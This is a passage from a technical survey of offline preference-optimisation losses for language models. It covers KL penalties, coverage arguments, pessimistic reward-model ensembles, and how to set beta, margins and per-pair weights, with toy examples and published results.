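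In its experiments, the KL loss did slightly better than REBEL's squared loss. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the policy's output to the human reference 73.8% of the time with the KL loss and 71.0% with REBEL for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and 83.9% against 82.5% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. For Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.5% against 52.0%, and the Arena-Hard score was 41.9% against 39.8%. But the KL version also leaves the reference model out of the gap, whereas REBEL keeps it in, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from replacing squared error.

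## Adding a KL penalty while fitting one or several reward models

A reward-difference loss sets a finite target for the log-ratio gap, but only for responses that appear in some pair. A separate KL penalty can constrain the policy on other responses, provided it averages over the right ones. With several reward models, the penalty can also determine which of them the policy fits, although the theorem supporting this use requires a condition that its proof omits.

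### Coverage and the unbounded KL

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare offline losses with reinforcement learning in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses a policy might give. They assume that the responses in the data come from the reference model, and they measure coverage by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below a constant C_glo for every possible policy, while local coverage requires it to stay below a constant only for policies within a given reverse KL of the reference model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee anything about the KL-constrained objective, while local coverage is enough for RLHF.

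The counterexample has three responses, and the reference model gives only two of them. It assumes that DPO's implicit rewards for those two responses have the right absolute level except for a small error, which is more than comparisons can provide. Suppose both rewards are too low by e. Each response then has exp(−e/β) times its optimal probability, and the remaining 1 − exp(−e/β) goes to the third response. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability there, and an error of 0.05 moves 39%. The reverse KL is then infinite because the reference model never gives the third response.

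They show that even a policy that exactly minimises the IPO loss can fail in this way, because the loss fixes only the ratio between the two covered responses. They conjecture that other offline losses have the same problem. The distillation loss certainly does, since the earlier policy that answers C 90% of the time fits the pair (A, B) perfectly. The reward model may well give C a sensible score, but the loss never uses it.

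The infinity is an idealisation, because a language model gives every text some probability. Global coverage therefore holds formally, but if the reference model gives some 200-token response an average probability of one half per token, C_glo is at least 2^200. The guarantee for DPO bounds the shortfall only to order C_glo times the reward error, so it is useless when C_glo is that large. The KL can also be very large without being infinite. If the reference model gives a stray text a probability of e^(−200), a policy that produces it 9.5% of the time adds about 19 nats to the reverse KL.

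Song and colleagues show that the forward KL can also be arbitrarily large while the average reward error goes to zero. In their construction, suppose the reference model gives one response with probability 1/160,000, and the policy's implicit reward is 20 too high on that response and exact on all others. The mean squared error over the reference model's responses is only 0.0025. But if β = 1 and the true rewards are similar across responses, the policy gives this response more than 99.9% of the time, and the forward KL is about 8 nats.

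RLHF avoids these failures because its reward model has bounded scores. If every score lies between −R and R, the exact solution's log-ratio, r/β − log Z(x), cannot exceed 2R/β, so the reverse KL cannot either. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model's scores for unseen responses were unbounded, but they consider this unrealistic because developers usually clip or normalise scores. Much of the difference between the methods therefore depends on the assumption that rewards are bounded, which seems fair.

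A small reverse KL also gives only limited protection against reward model errors. A policy 1 nat from the reference model can still give 1% of its probability to a response that the reference model produces e^100 times less often than the policy does, because 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the reward model is wrong about that response, its average error can be tiny on the data but large under the policy.

### Estimating the penalty on fresh samples

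The remedy of Song and colleagues is Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds λ KL(π_θ || π_ref) to the DPO loss and estimates it on new responses from the policy. These responses need no labels or reward scores. At each step, HyPO does the following:

1. Compute the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs.
2. Generate two responses to each prompt with the current policy.
3. Compute the log-ratio of each new response and subtract that of the other.
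4. Use the differences, held fixed, as weights for lowering the log-probabilities of the new responses.

With two responses per prompt, steps 3 and 4 amount to gradient descent on the squared difference between the responses' log-ratios. On average, this follows the gradient of the reverse KL, as explained earlier. If the policy starts to answer C, the penalty soon includes C.

In a test on summarising Reddit posts, HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did and won more comparisons judged by GPT-4. The results are averages over three runs.

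| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so even HyPO's policies moved far from the reference policy, by at least half a nat per token. The standard deviations of the win rates were mostly around 2 points, so the result is clearer for the KL than for quality. On general chat with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. However, the chat version of HyPO also penalised length, so the KL term may not explain the gain.

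HyPO trains more slowly than DPO because it has to generate text, although Song and colleagues describe it as preserving DPO's efficiency. Training took 4 to 5 hours on summaries, compared with 1 to 2 for DPO, and 18 hours on chat, compared with 3. HyPO does avoid a reward model and the extra value network of standard reinforcement learning, but its win rate was lower than full reinforcement learning had reached in an earlier study with a similar set-up.

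### Using the forward KL offline

The forward KL, KL(π_ref || π_θ), averages over responses from the reference model, which is fixed, so one can generate the responses once, before training. Apart from a constant, the penalty is the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over these responses, so minimising it is supervised training on the reference model's own output.

On the toy prompt with only the pair (A, B), many policies fit the reward gap of 1 exactly. Of these, the policy with the smallest forward KL gives A 0.655, B 0.145 and C 0.200, so C keeps its probability under the reference model. The policy with the smallest reverse KL gives C 0.215. Minimising either KL prevents the policy from collapsing onto C, but neither gives C the correct probability of 0.042, because neither uses C's reward.

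The two directions differ more on rare text. If a policy answers like the reference model 90% of the time and otherwise produces a gibberish string that has probability e^(−200) under the reference model, its forward KL is −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, and its reverse KL is 19.7 nats. The forward KL would be the same however improbable the gibberish was. If a policy instead drops answers that make up 10% of the reference model's output and scales up the rest, its reverse KL is 0.105 nats and its forward KL is infinite. The offline penalty is therefore good at preserving the reference model's usual answers but poor at preventing occasional nonsense.

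Fisch and colleagues estimated the forward KL on samples from the reference model rather than on the responses in the preference data. The two are equivalent only if the reference model generated the preference data, and the samples had worked slightly better in early experiments. The penalty reduced the rise in KL, as intended. It also slowed the fall in the log-probabilities of both winning and losing responses, although it was not computed on either. This suggests that the penalty also affects similar text through shared weights.

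### The pessimistic objective

Fisch and colleagues arrived at the forward KL from a different problem, which is that nobody knows which reward model is right. They take a set S of plausible reward models and look for the policy that maximises

min over r in S of {E_π[r] − E_ref[r]} − β KL(π || π_ref).

The difference in braces is the policy's advantage, its expected score minus the reference model's. Using the advantage prevents a reward model from counting as the worst case merely because all its scores are low. The reference model has a value of zero under every reward model, so the best policy's worst-case value is at least zero. The best policy's advantage under each reward model must therefore be at least as large as its KL penalty.

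Fisch and colleagues want the smallest set of reward models that contains a reasonable approximation to what people want. If the set is too large, some member will penalise any change to the policy, which then has to stay at the reference model.

To solve the problem, they swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the policy responds to a reward model that is already fixed. The best response is the reward-tilted policy π_r, and from the earlier identity its value is

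β log Z_r − E_ref[r].

The logarithm of π_r/π_ref is r/β − log Z_r, so the forward KL is

KL(π_ref || π_r) = −E_ref[r/β − log Z_r] = log Z_r − E_ref[r]/β.

Multiplying by β gives the value above. The remaining minimum therefore selects the reward model whose tilted policy has the smallest KL(π_ref || π_r). This result is Theorem 2 of Fisch and colleagues, and it shows how an objective containing a reverse KL leads to a forward KL.

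### Two reward models that disagree

To test the theorem on a small example, let the reference probabilities again be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with β = 1. One reward model scores A, B and C as (2, 1, 0) and the other as (1, 2, 0), so both score C lowest but they differ on which response is best. The table gives the value of several policies (advantage minus KL penalty) under each reward model.

| Policy | Value under (2, 1, 0) | Value under (1, 2, 0) | Worst case |
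|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted to (2, 1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Fitted to (1, 2, 0) | −0.20 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| Fitted to the average, (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Fitted to the best blend | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The forward KLs of the two fitted policies are 0.25 and 0.23, so the theorem selects the one fitted to (1, 2, 0). Its worst-case value is the lowest in the table, but it is also lower than the value of not training. The true optimum corresponds to a blend of the two reward models, with about 46% weight on (2, 1, 0) and 54% on (1, 2, 0). It lowers the probability of C, which both reward models score lowest, and doesn't favour either A or B by much.

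The error is in the swap, which the appendix justifies on the grounds that the objective is linear in the reward and convex in the policy. (It is concave in the policy, which is what the argument needs.) But linearity in the reward is enough only if the set of rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The appendix does not include this assumption, and the theorem defines S as a list of k reward models. The theorem as stated is therefore false for some lists of two or more models.

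Adding all the blends to S repairs the theorem. The smallest forward KL among the blends is 0.13, which equals the best worst-case value. Adding them matters most when reward models contradict each other. If S contains (2, 1, 0) and its opposite, (−2, −1, 0), any gain under one is a loss under the other, so the policy should stay at the reference model. The original theorem instead gives the policy for (2, 1, 0), which has a worst-case value of −0.63. With the blends included, the two reward models cancel and the policy stays at the reference model.

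The original theorem does hold when the selected reward model's tilted policy has its lowest value under that same model. This is true for (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0), which differ only in scale, and the resulting policy is then based on the smaller scores, which is sensible.

### What the practical loss selects

Nobody can search directly over exactly tilted policies, so Fisch and colleagues turn the requirement that the policy match some reward model into a penalty. Their loss is

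min over i of L_distill(r_i, π_θ) + γ KL(π_ref || π_θ),

where L_distill is the squared loss on reward gaps from earlier. A larger γ allows a worse fit in return for staying closer to the reference model.

Under their Proposition 4, γ can be interpreted as a measure of doubt about the reward models. Let λ be the distillation loss of the policy that minimises the sum. Any other policy that fits at least as well must have a forward KL at least as large, since otherwise its sum would be smaller. The minimiser is therefore the policy closest to the reference model among those with a distillation loss of at most λ. The implicit rewards of these policies form a larger set, containing every reward whose gaps differ from those of some r_i by at most λ in mean square.

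With a single reward model, this larger set is a ball around that model, which is convex, so the swap is valid and the method maximises the worst case. With several reward models, the set is a union of balls, which is generally not convex, so the pessimistic reading is better founded for one reward model than for an ensemble.

On the toy pair (A, B), this pessimism with γ = 1 reduces the fitted gap from 1 to 0.93. The implied set contains every reward whose gap between A and B is between 0.93 and 1.07, with any score for C. Some of these rewards score C very low, which penalises making it more likely, and others score it very high, which penalises making it less likely. The only safe choice is to leave C's probability at 0.2. This prevents the collapse onto C but lowers the expected reward, which is 1.46 with a very small γ, against 1.74 for the reward-tilted policy.

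Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how well the policy generalises. Song and colleagues point out that a policy can correctly favour responses outside the data. Suppose three equally likely responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, the pairs contain only the two worse ones, and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in features that also determine the reward. (The printed example reverses the rewards, which would make the unseen response the worst.) With β = 1, fitting the observed gap of 4.5 gives the optimal policy, which assigns 98.9% of the probability to the unseen response. The probability of the preferred response in the pairs falls from 33% to 1.1%. A strong penalty would have prevented most of the gain in reward.

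They also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each, using comparisons among only 50 of them. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. In another simulation, where responses shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality. A language model is somewhere between these cases, and a developer can't easily tell where for a given prompt.

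In the practical loss for an ensemble, Fisch and colleagues take the minimum over reward models separately for each mini-batch. At the start of training every log-ratio gap is zero, so the distillation loss is the mean squared reward gap, and the minimum comes from whichever reward model has the smallest gaps on that batch. This is somewhat cautious when the gaps are small because the model is uncertain about those responses. But it also favours a model whose scores are merely on a smaller scale across all prompts, so the ensemble's members need a common scale.

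Later in training, the minimum selects the reward model that the policy already fits best, and the update improves that fit further. In the example with two reward models, both have a total squared gap of 6 over the three pairs, so chance or the small KL term determines which one is selected. The policy then moves towards that model and away from the other. The minimum can also select different reward models for different batches, so the policy may combine parts of several reward models and match none of them, even though the worst-case objective allows only one reward model for all prompts.

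Fisch and colleagues recorded which reward model in their ensemble best matched the policy on each training example. The reward models were trained on data with different preferences for length. When the policy's data favoured short responses, the best match was usually a reward model trained on data that favoured long ones, and vice versa. They suggest that the ensemble works because the policy can learn from reward models that don't share its data's bias. That is plausible, but these models may also match best simply because their opposite bias shrinks the reward gaps on those pairs, and counting matches cannot show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, selecting the best-fitting reward model is quite different from guarding against the worst one.

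A simple alternative is to average the distillation losses over the reward models. A sum of squared differences is smallest at the mean, so the policy then fits the average reward gaps. In the example, this gives a worst-case value of 0.11, close to that of the best blend. Averaging doesn't solve the worst-case problem in general, because one reward model with very large scores can dominate the average.

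### The same penalty on plain DPO

A forward KL penalty can also be added to DPO without a reward model. Fisch and colleagues call this pessimistic DPO. The implied set contains every implicit reward whose DPO loss is within λ of the minimum. Because the loss hardly changes once a reward gap is large, the set includes finite rewards, and the penalty favours these over infinite ones. This set is also convex, so the worst-case interpretation holds.

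Fisch and colleagues derive a finite target for the gap by estimating the penalty on the winners and losers themselves. For a fixed winner's probability, DPO's push on the loser, βσ(−βΔ), then balances the penalty γ when

βΔ = log(β/γ − 1).

With γ = 0.1β, the target is about 2.2, the same as for label smoothing with a 10% error rate. But the loss does not rise quadratically beyond the target, so it avoids IPO's problem with chained comparisons. Adding the comparison of A with C to the earlier chain barely changed the solution.

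This target does not carry over to a penalty that averages over the reference model's full distribution. If every response has its own parameter, then as a losing response's probability approaches zero, the penalty's gradient on it is only γ times its probability under the reference model. For a 200-token losing response with a reference probability of 2^(−200), and with β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the gradients of the penalty and the preference loss balance at a gap of about 141. The optimum is finite, but too large to restrain that pair in practice. In a real model, the penalty has to restrain the losing response through weights it shares with the reference model's usual answers.

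### Other ways to anchor the policy

Other anchors average over text the developer already has, so they need no fresh samples. Their effect on responses outside the pairs depends on which text is used. For the toy pair (A, B), the table shows C's probability under the policy with the smallest penalty among those that fit the reward gap exactly.

| Penalty | Responses it averages over | Probability of C |
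|---|---|---|
| KL(π_θ \|\| π_ref) | Fresh responses from the policy | 0.215 |
| KL(π_ref \|\| π_θ) | Stored responses from the reference model | 0.200 |
| Supervised loss on earlier training examples | Examples used to train the reference model | 0.200 if they match the reference model |
| Supervised loss on winners | Winners in the pairs | 0 |
| Chi-squared term inside DPO's loss | Both responses in the pairs | Not determined |

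*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* replaces the reverse KL with a supervised loss on the reference model's training examples. This loss matches the forward KL up to a constant if the reference model has learned the distribution of those examples. The preference term also omits the reference model, so training doesn't need to keep that model in memory or store its probabilities. But the supervised loss ties the new model to the examples themselves, and long training can overfit them. Because the preference term keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses, only the supervised loss limits how far the model moves.

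A supervised loss on the winners costs even less, because DPO already computes their log-probabilities. Pessimism gives a reason for it. Fisch and colleagues note that the advantage can use any baseline policy instead of the reference model. If the baseline is the distribution of winners, the same derivation selects the reward whose tilted policy minimises

−β E_winners[log π_r(y|x)],

plus a constant, which is the supervised loss on winners. This is presumably the sense in which *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) has the subtitle "Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer", where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. Song and colleagues group that method with those that add a forward KL to DPO, but the two anchors coincide only if the winners follow the reference model's distribution.

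Winning responses usually don't follow the reference model's distribution, even when the reference model wrote both responses in each pair. On the toy prompt, suppose people compare two random responses from the reference model and choose by the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. The winner is then A 65% of the time, B 26% and C 10%, which is already partway from the reference model to the reward-tilted policy. The supervised loss therefore moves the policy towards better answers, and it directly opposes a fall in the winner's probability. If a stronger model wrote the winners, the loss can also move the policy well away from the reference model. When the pairs contain only A and B, it drives C's probability to zero, which is nearly right here but would be wrong if C were the best response.

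A policy can make a few responses enormously more likely than the reference model does and still have a small KL, a weakness that the chi-squared divergence addresses. If w is π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the reverse KL is the average of log w over the policy's responses, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of w over the same responses, minus 1. A response with 1% of the policy's probability and w = e^100 adds 1 nat to the KL but 0.01 × e^100 to the chi-squared divergence. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* that Huang and colleagues (2025), among others, have explored this divergence, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

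One can use it offline without estimating it at all. Adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL in the KL-constrained objective, both with weight β, and setting the derivative to zero gives

r(x, y) = β(log w + w) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels within a pair as before, so DPO or a difference loss changes only in that each log-ratio log w becomes log w + w. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 and a loser that keeps its reference probability, the winner becomes about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model with the KL penalty alone, and 8.8 times as likely with the chi-squared term added.

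The additional term limits how much probability responses in the data gain, but it does little when they lose probability. On the pair (A, B) with β = 1, a policy with probabilities of about 0.080 for A, 0.020 for B and 0.900 for C still fits the gap exactly. As w approaches zero for both A and B, the additional term vanishes and the loss behaves like the original one. Penalising the move to C would require a direct estimate of the divergence. The divergence equals the average of w² over the reference model's responses, minus 1, so stored samples could in principle provide that estimate, but a few responses with a very large w would dominate it.

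Jiang and colleagues regularise the model's internal representations instead of its probabilities. They argue that distances between token sequences are a poor measure of meaning, since "Hi there" is close to "Hit there" and far from "Good morning to you". Their method, GANPO, penalises differences between the final-layer hidden states of the policy and those of the reference model. These states have no explicit probability density, so the method can't compute a KL between them. It borrows a technique from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to detect the output of another:

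1. Run the policy and the frozen reference model on the winner and the loser of each pair, and keep the four sets of hidden states.
2. Train one discriminator, a classifier, to give the reference model's states on winners a higher score than the policy's, and the policy's states on winners a higher score than the reference model's states on losers.
3. Train another discriminator on the losers in the same way, with the roles of winner and loser exchanged.
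4. Update the policy with the DPO loss plus a weighted term for making its states hard to tell from the reference model's.

With ideal discriminators, the penalty is zero only when the two distributions of hidden states are the same. Computing it requires no generation, because both models only process responses already in the dataset. For the same reason, it does not directly constrain the policy on text outside the dataset, and a small penalty does not bound the policy's KL from the reference model. Any constraint on other text has to come from generalisation. This may work better for hidden states than for token probabilities if hidden states capture meaning as Jiang and colleagues hope, but the dataset's limited coverage would still be a problem.

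## Setting the coefficients, margins and weights

In a difference loss with a separate KL penalty, β scales the policy's log-ratio gaps, η scales the reward gaps and γ weights the penalty. The effects of these three coefficients overlap, so a developer who searches over them independently will try many combinations that lead to the same policy. Some methods also give each pair its own coefficient, usually based on a reward model's scores. Most of these per-pair coefficients change how fast a ranking loss widens the log-ratio gap but don't set a finite target for it.

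### Which coefficients are redundant

An exact fit sets βΔ equal to η times the reward gap, so the fitted log-ratio gap is η/β times the reward gap. Doubling both coefficients leaves it unchanged. In the squared loss, their common scale factors out:

(βΔ − η × reward gap)² = β² [Δ − (η/β) × reward gap]².

Multiplying both β and η by 10 multiplies every gradient by 100. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 100. Optimisers such as Adam remove most of this effect because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. Without a KL penalty, one can fix η at 1 in the squared loss without loss of generality.

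With a penalty, the common scale matters again. Dividing the whole loss by β² gives

[Δ − (η/β) × reward gap]² + (γ/β²) × KL,

so the solution depends on two numbers, η/β and γ/β². In the earlier toy example with the pair (A, B), setting all three coefficients to 1 reduced the fitted gap from 1 to 0.93. If β and η both fall to 0.1 while γ stays at 1, the target is still 1 but the penalty is 100 times heavier relative to the fit, and the fitted gap falls to about 0.10.

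In the KL version of the loss, the common scale also determines how soon a pair saturates, because a pair's weight near the optimum is p(1 − p), where p is the scaled win probability. With β = η = 0.1, a pair with a reward gap of 5 has 94% of the weight of a pair with a gap of 1. This falls to 3.4% with β = η = 1 and to 0.04% with β = η = 2. All three settings have the same exact solution, but with β = η = 2 the model will hardly fit the large gap in any realistic amount of training.

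### What a value of β asks for

Training multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by the exponential of the log-ratio gap. The table gives the gap, with this factor in brackets, for a difference loss with η = 1 and a reward gap of 1, and for IPO in its original form. DPO has no finite target on a pair with one label, so its column gives the gap at which the policy's implied win probability reaches 99%.

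| β | Difference loss | IPO | DPO, implied win of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 (3 × 10^43) | 50 (5 × 10^21) | 460 |
| 0.1 | 10 (22,000) | 5 (148) | 46 |
| 1 | 1 (2.7) | 0.5 (1.6) | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 (1.1) | 0.05 (1.05) | 0.46 |

For a 200-token response, the gap of 10 at β = 0.1 averages 0.05 nats per token, and the gap of 100 at β = 0.01 averages 0.5.

The table also shows why a β chosen for one loss is a poor guide to the right β for another. At β = 0.1, the difference loss stops at a gap of 10 and IPO at a gap of 5, while DPO still pushes fairly strongly to widen the gap at both points. IPO also has two forms with different targets. *Margin Adaptive DPO* uses the original, while Tang and colleagues use the one with twice the target, as do Fisch and colleagues in their analysis. At β = 0.1, the original target corresponds to odds of 148 and the doubled target to odds of 22,000.

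Some losses divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, so their β is on a different scale. In one of their proofs in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) match the two scales by multiplying the β for summed log-ratios by the average response length. If responses average 200 tokens, a β of 0.1 on summed log-ratios corresponds to 20 on per-token averages, and a per-token β of 5 corresponds to 0.025 on sums. The match is exact only at the average length. A per-token β of 20 is equivalent to a summed β of 0.4 for a pair of 50-token responses, and 0.025 for a pair of 800-token responses. Khorasani and colleagues warn that matching the numbers does not give equal KL regularisation.

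### Putting reward scores on a known scale

All these figures assume that a reward gap of 1 means the same thing for every reward model. If gaps are typically 0.5 in one reward model and 5 in another, a β of 0.1 sets target odds of 148 for the first and 5 × 10^21 for the second.

Real reward scores can be far from the Bradley-Terry scale. As a stress test, *Margin Adaptive DPO* reversed the labels on 30% of the training pairs in a dataset of Reddit summaries. The reversed pairs all had an estimated reward gap above 7. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 7 implies that about one annotator in 1,100 would choose the other response. Such strong agreement is implausible for 30% of summary comparisons, so the reward model was presumably far too confident on its own training data. A difference loss fitted to those scores with β = 0.1 would have a target log-ratio gap of at least 70 on these pairs.

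The simplest precaution is to divide all reward gaps by their standard deviation over the dataset before choosing β. The standard deviation should be that of the gaps, not the raw scores, because raw scores also vary from prompt to prompt and that variation cancels within a pair. Using one divisor for the whole dataset preserves the difference between prompts whose answers have nearly equal rewards and prompts whose answers vary widely. Mao and colleagues divide separately for each prompt, which removes this difference. With β = 0.1 and η = 1, the target log-ratio gap for two responses one standard deviation apart is then 10, whichever reward model supplied the scores.

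Standardisation makes values of β comparable across reward models, but it doesn't calibrate the scores. For the KL loss, it is better to choose η on held-out labelled pairs by minimising the average of −log σ(η × reward gap). If the reward gaps are twice as large as they should be, the best η is 0.5. Calibration also resolves the redundancy by fixing η, which leaves β to control how far the policy moves.

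### What sweeps of β have found

Tang and colleagues' 2024 comparison across losses is still the widest. They trained summarisation models with all six losses in their family, at a range of values of β and two learning rates, for 20,000 steps each. Every 2,000 steps they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to measure how often the policy's summaries beat those of a fixed baseline. They took the 90th percentile of these win rates over training as an estimate of the best performance at each β.

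The squared loss and the truncated quadratic did best at a β of about 1, and most of the other losses at about 10. With DPO, a β of 0.01 soon led to a large KL divergence and poor summaries, while a β of 100 kept the policy too close to its starting point. The six losses reached similar best win rates at similar KL divergences, so the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

The expansion around the reference model predicts the direction of the difference but not its size. Near the reference model, DPO behaves like IPO with half the β, which would put DPO's best β at about 2. The rest of the gap may arise further from the reference model, where the squared loss penalises margins that exceed its target while the logistic loss continues to favour larger ones. It may also be noise, since a separate breakdown for DPO alone puts its best β near 1.

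The best β transferred poorly between two experiments by Tang and colleagues on the same task. The second experiment used a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge and a different opponent, and all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1. For most losses, the best β had moved by a factor of 10 or more.

Later papers have usually searched a narrower range, or none. The table lists the settings of four studies.

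| Study | Policy and data | β | Learning rate | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 2024 | Summarisation models, Reddit summaries | Sweep including 0.01 and 100 | 1e-5 and 3e-5 | 20,000 steps |
| Fisch and colleagues, 2024 | PaLM 2 XS, Reddit summaries | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 | 1e-6 | 10,000 steps, batches of 16 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Alpaca 7B, assistant dialogues | 0.2 | 1e-6 | One epoch |
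| *Margin Adaptive DPO*, 2025 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Reddit summaries | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | Not compared here | Not compared here |

Fisch and colleagues chose β on validation data, separately for each method and dataset, and the best value changed with the bias in the preferences. The third row comes from *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose method weights pairs by their reward gaps.

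Tuning over a narrow range of coefficients can decide a comparison between methods. *Margin Adaptive DPO* tuned β for every method over the same three values and found that its own method beat IPO by 65 to 68 points of net win rate (wins minus losses). It attributes this to IPO's uniform target being too rigid. But IPO's target gap is 5 at the largest β in the range, 0.1, and 50 at the smallest. Using the same form of the loss, Tang and colleagues found that IPO did best with β at about 0.5 under one judge and at 0.05 to 0.5 under the other. The range covers only the bottom of that interval, so at least part of IPO's poor result may come from using a range that suits DPO better.

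The record of β-DPO, a method from 2024, is even more erratic. It adjusts β for each batch:

β_batch = β [1 + m (average log-ratio gap − h₀)],

where m lies between 0 and 1 and h₀ is a threshold. Batches that the policy already separates well get a larger β, and so a more conservative update. *Margin Adaptive DPO* points out that β_batch can become negative. This could happen at the very first step, when every log-ratio gap is zero. With m = 0.5 and h₀ = 3, the formula gives −0.5β, and a negative β reverses the loss, so that training favours the losers.

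In the tests of *Margin Adaptive DPO*, β-DPO was the strongest rival, losing by 2 to 11 points of net win rate, while ordinary DPO lost by 31 to 35. Khorasani and colleagues ran β-DPO with settings from earlier work that they did not fully retune, and it won 24.5% of comparisons against DPO with a 1-billion-parameter model and 8.7% with an 8-billion-parameter model, whose responses were more than twice as long as DPO's. The two papers used different data and models, so tuning may not fully explain the difference. Still, a difference this large is a reason to distrust any comparison in which only the proposed method was carefully tuned.

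### The weight on a separate KL penalty

Fisch and colleagues define γ in two contradictory ways, so anyone reusing their values has to work out which definition applies. In the derivation, α weights the distillation loss and β weights the forward KL, and dividing by α gives γ = β/α. In the description of the experiments, γ is α/β. Under both definitions, γ is supposed to rise from 10^(−4) to 10^(−2) during training. Under the first, the weight of the KL penalty starts at a ten-thousandth of the weight of the distillation loss and rises to a hundredth. Under the second, the KL penalty would start with 10,000 times the weight of the distillation loss, and the policy would barely leave the reference model. Since the trained policies clearly improved on the reference model, the experiments almost certainly used the first definition.

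Gradually increasing γ seems unnecessary. In later runs with an ensemble of reward models, Fisch and colleagues found that a constant γ performed about as well, so there is one fewer schedule to tune.

A given γ has a stronger effect as β falls, which is another reason to settle β first. With a reward gap of 1, η = 1 and γ = 0.01, the penalty reduces the fitted gap on the toy pair (A, B) by about 0.1% when β = 1, 1.5% when β = 0.1 and 15% when β = 0.01. If DPO replaces the squared loss and the penalty is estimated on the winners and losers themselves, the target gap is positive only while γ is less than half of β. A γ of 0.01 is then light at β = 1 but would outweigh the preferences at β = 0.01.

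### Offsets and weights from a reward model

Instead of using reward gaps as targets, a developer can keep the DPO loss and use them to adjust each pair. ODPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced in 2024, subtracts an offset inside the logistic function:

L = −log σ(βΔ − offset).

The offset grows with the reward model's gap and sets a desired minimum for βΔ. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −β σ(offset − βΔ), which is always negative, so minimising the loss keeps increasing Δ even after βΔ has passed the offset. With β = 1 and an offset of 1, the derivative at Δ = 1 is −0.5, whereas the squared difference loss has zero gradient there.

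Wang and colleagues multiply the loss by a weight instead:

L = −(reward gap)^α × log σ(βΔ),

with α between 0 and 1. (This α has nothing to do with that of Fisch and colleagues.) The weight makes a pair with a large reward gap pull harder, but the loss on that pair still approaches its minimum only as Δ goes to infinity. If a pair had many labels and one weight, the weight would not move its optimum at all.

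For a single pair whose gap can move freely, the earlier gradient-descent solution shows how much information each adjustment passes on. After long training with DPO, βΔ is about log(β²t). An offset adds its full value to βΔ, while a weight adds only its logarithm. The table gives the log-ratio gaps for two such pairs at β = 1, when DPO has reached a gap of 5.

| Method | Pair with a reward gap of 1 | Pair with a reward gap of 3 |
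|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Weight equal to the reward gap | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Offset equal to the reward gap | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Squared difference loss | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The gaps for the two pairs differ by 2 under both the offset and the difference loss, so the offset reflects how much better one response is. But it doesn't fix the size of the gaps, which keep growing together. With the weight, the gaps differ by only 1.1, and with α = 0.5 the difference would be about half that.

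Weights have another problem when the reward model disagrees with the label, because the reward gap is then negative. With α = 1 the loss changes sign and has no lower bound, and with α = 0.5 the weight is the square root of a negative number. Such pairs are common; the reward model that Wang and colleagues used on Reddit summaries agreed with people on 71.5% of the test pairs. A developer has to decide whether to drop the pairs with a negative gap, relabel them or give them a small positive weight.

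Wang and colleagues tested the weights on Alpaca 7B with Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. Under a reward model not used in training, the starting model averaged −1.068 and the DPO model −1.010. Weighting raised the DPO model's score to −0.961 with α = 0.5 and −0.962 with α = 1. This gain is small in absolute terms but almost as large as DPO's gain over the starting model, and the value of α hardly mattered.

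They also trained a model to predict the reward difference from both responses at once, reasoning that people find it easier to compare two answers than to rate one. Two extra loss terms push the prediction towards zero when the responses are identical and towards the opposite sign when they are swapped. Nothing makes the predictions consistent across pairs. This does no harm when they are used as weights, but using them as targets for a difference loss could bring back IPO's problem with chained comparisons.

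### Margin-adaptive weights

*Margin Adaptive DPO* takes the opposite view of which pairs deserve attention. Its premise is that DPO overfits pairs with a large reward gap and learns too little from close ones, so it raises the weight of the close ones. Writing h for the reward gap in favour of the labelled winner, the weight on the DPO loss is

σ(c × h) / σ(h).

The coefficient c exceeds 1 for small gaps, equals 1 at a threshold τ, and falls below 1 for larger gaps.

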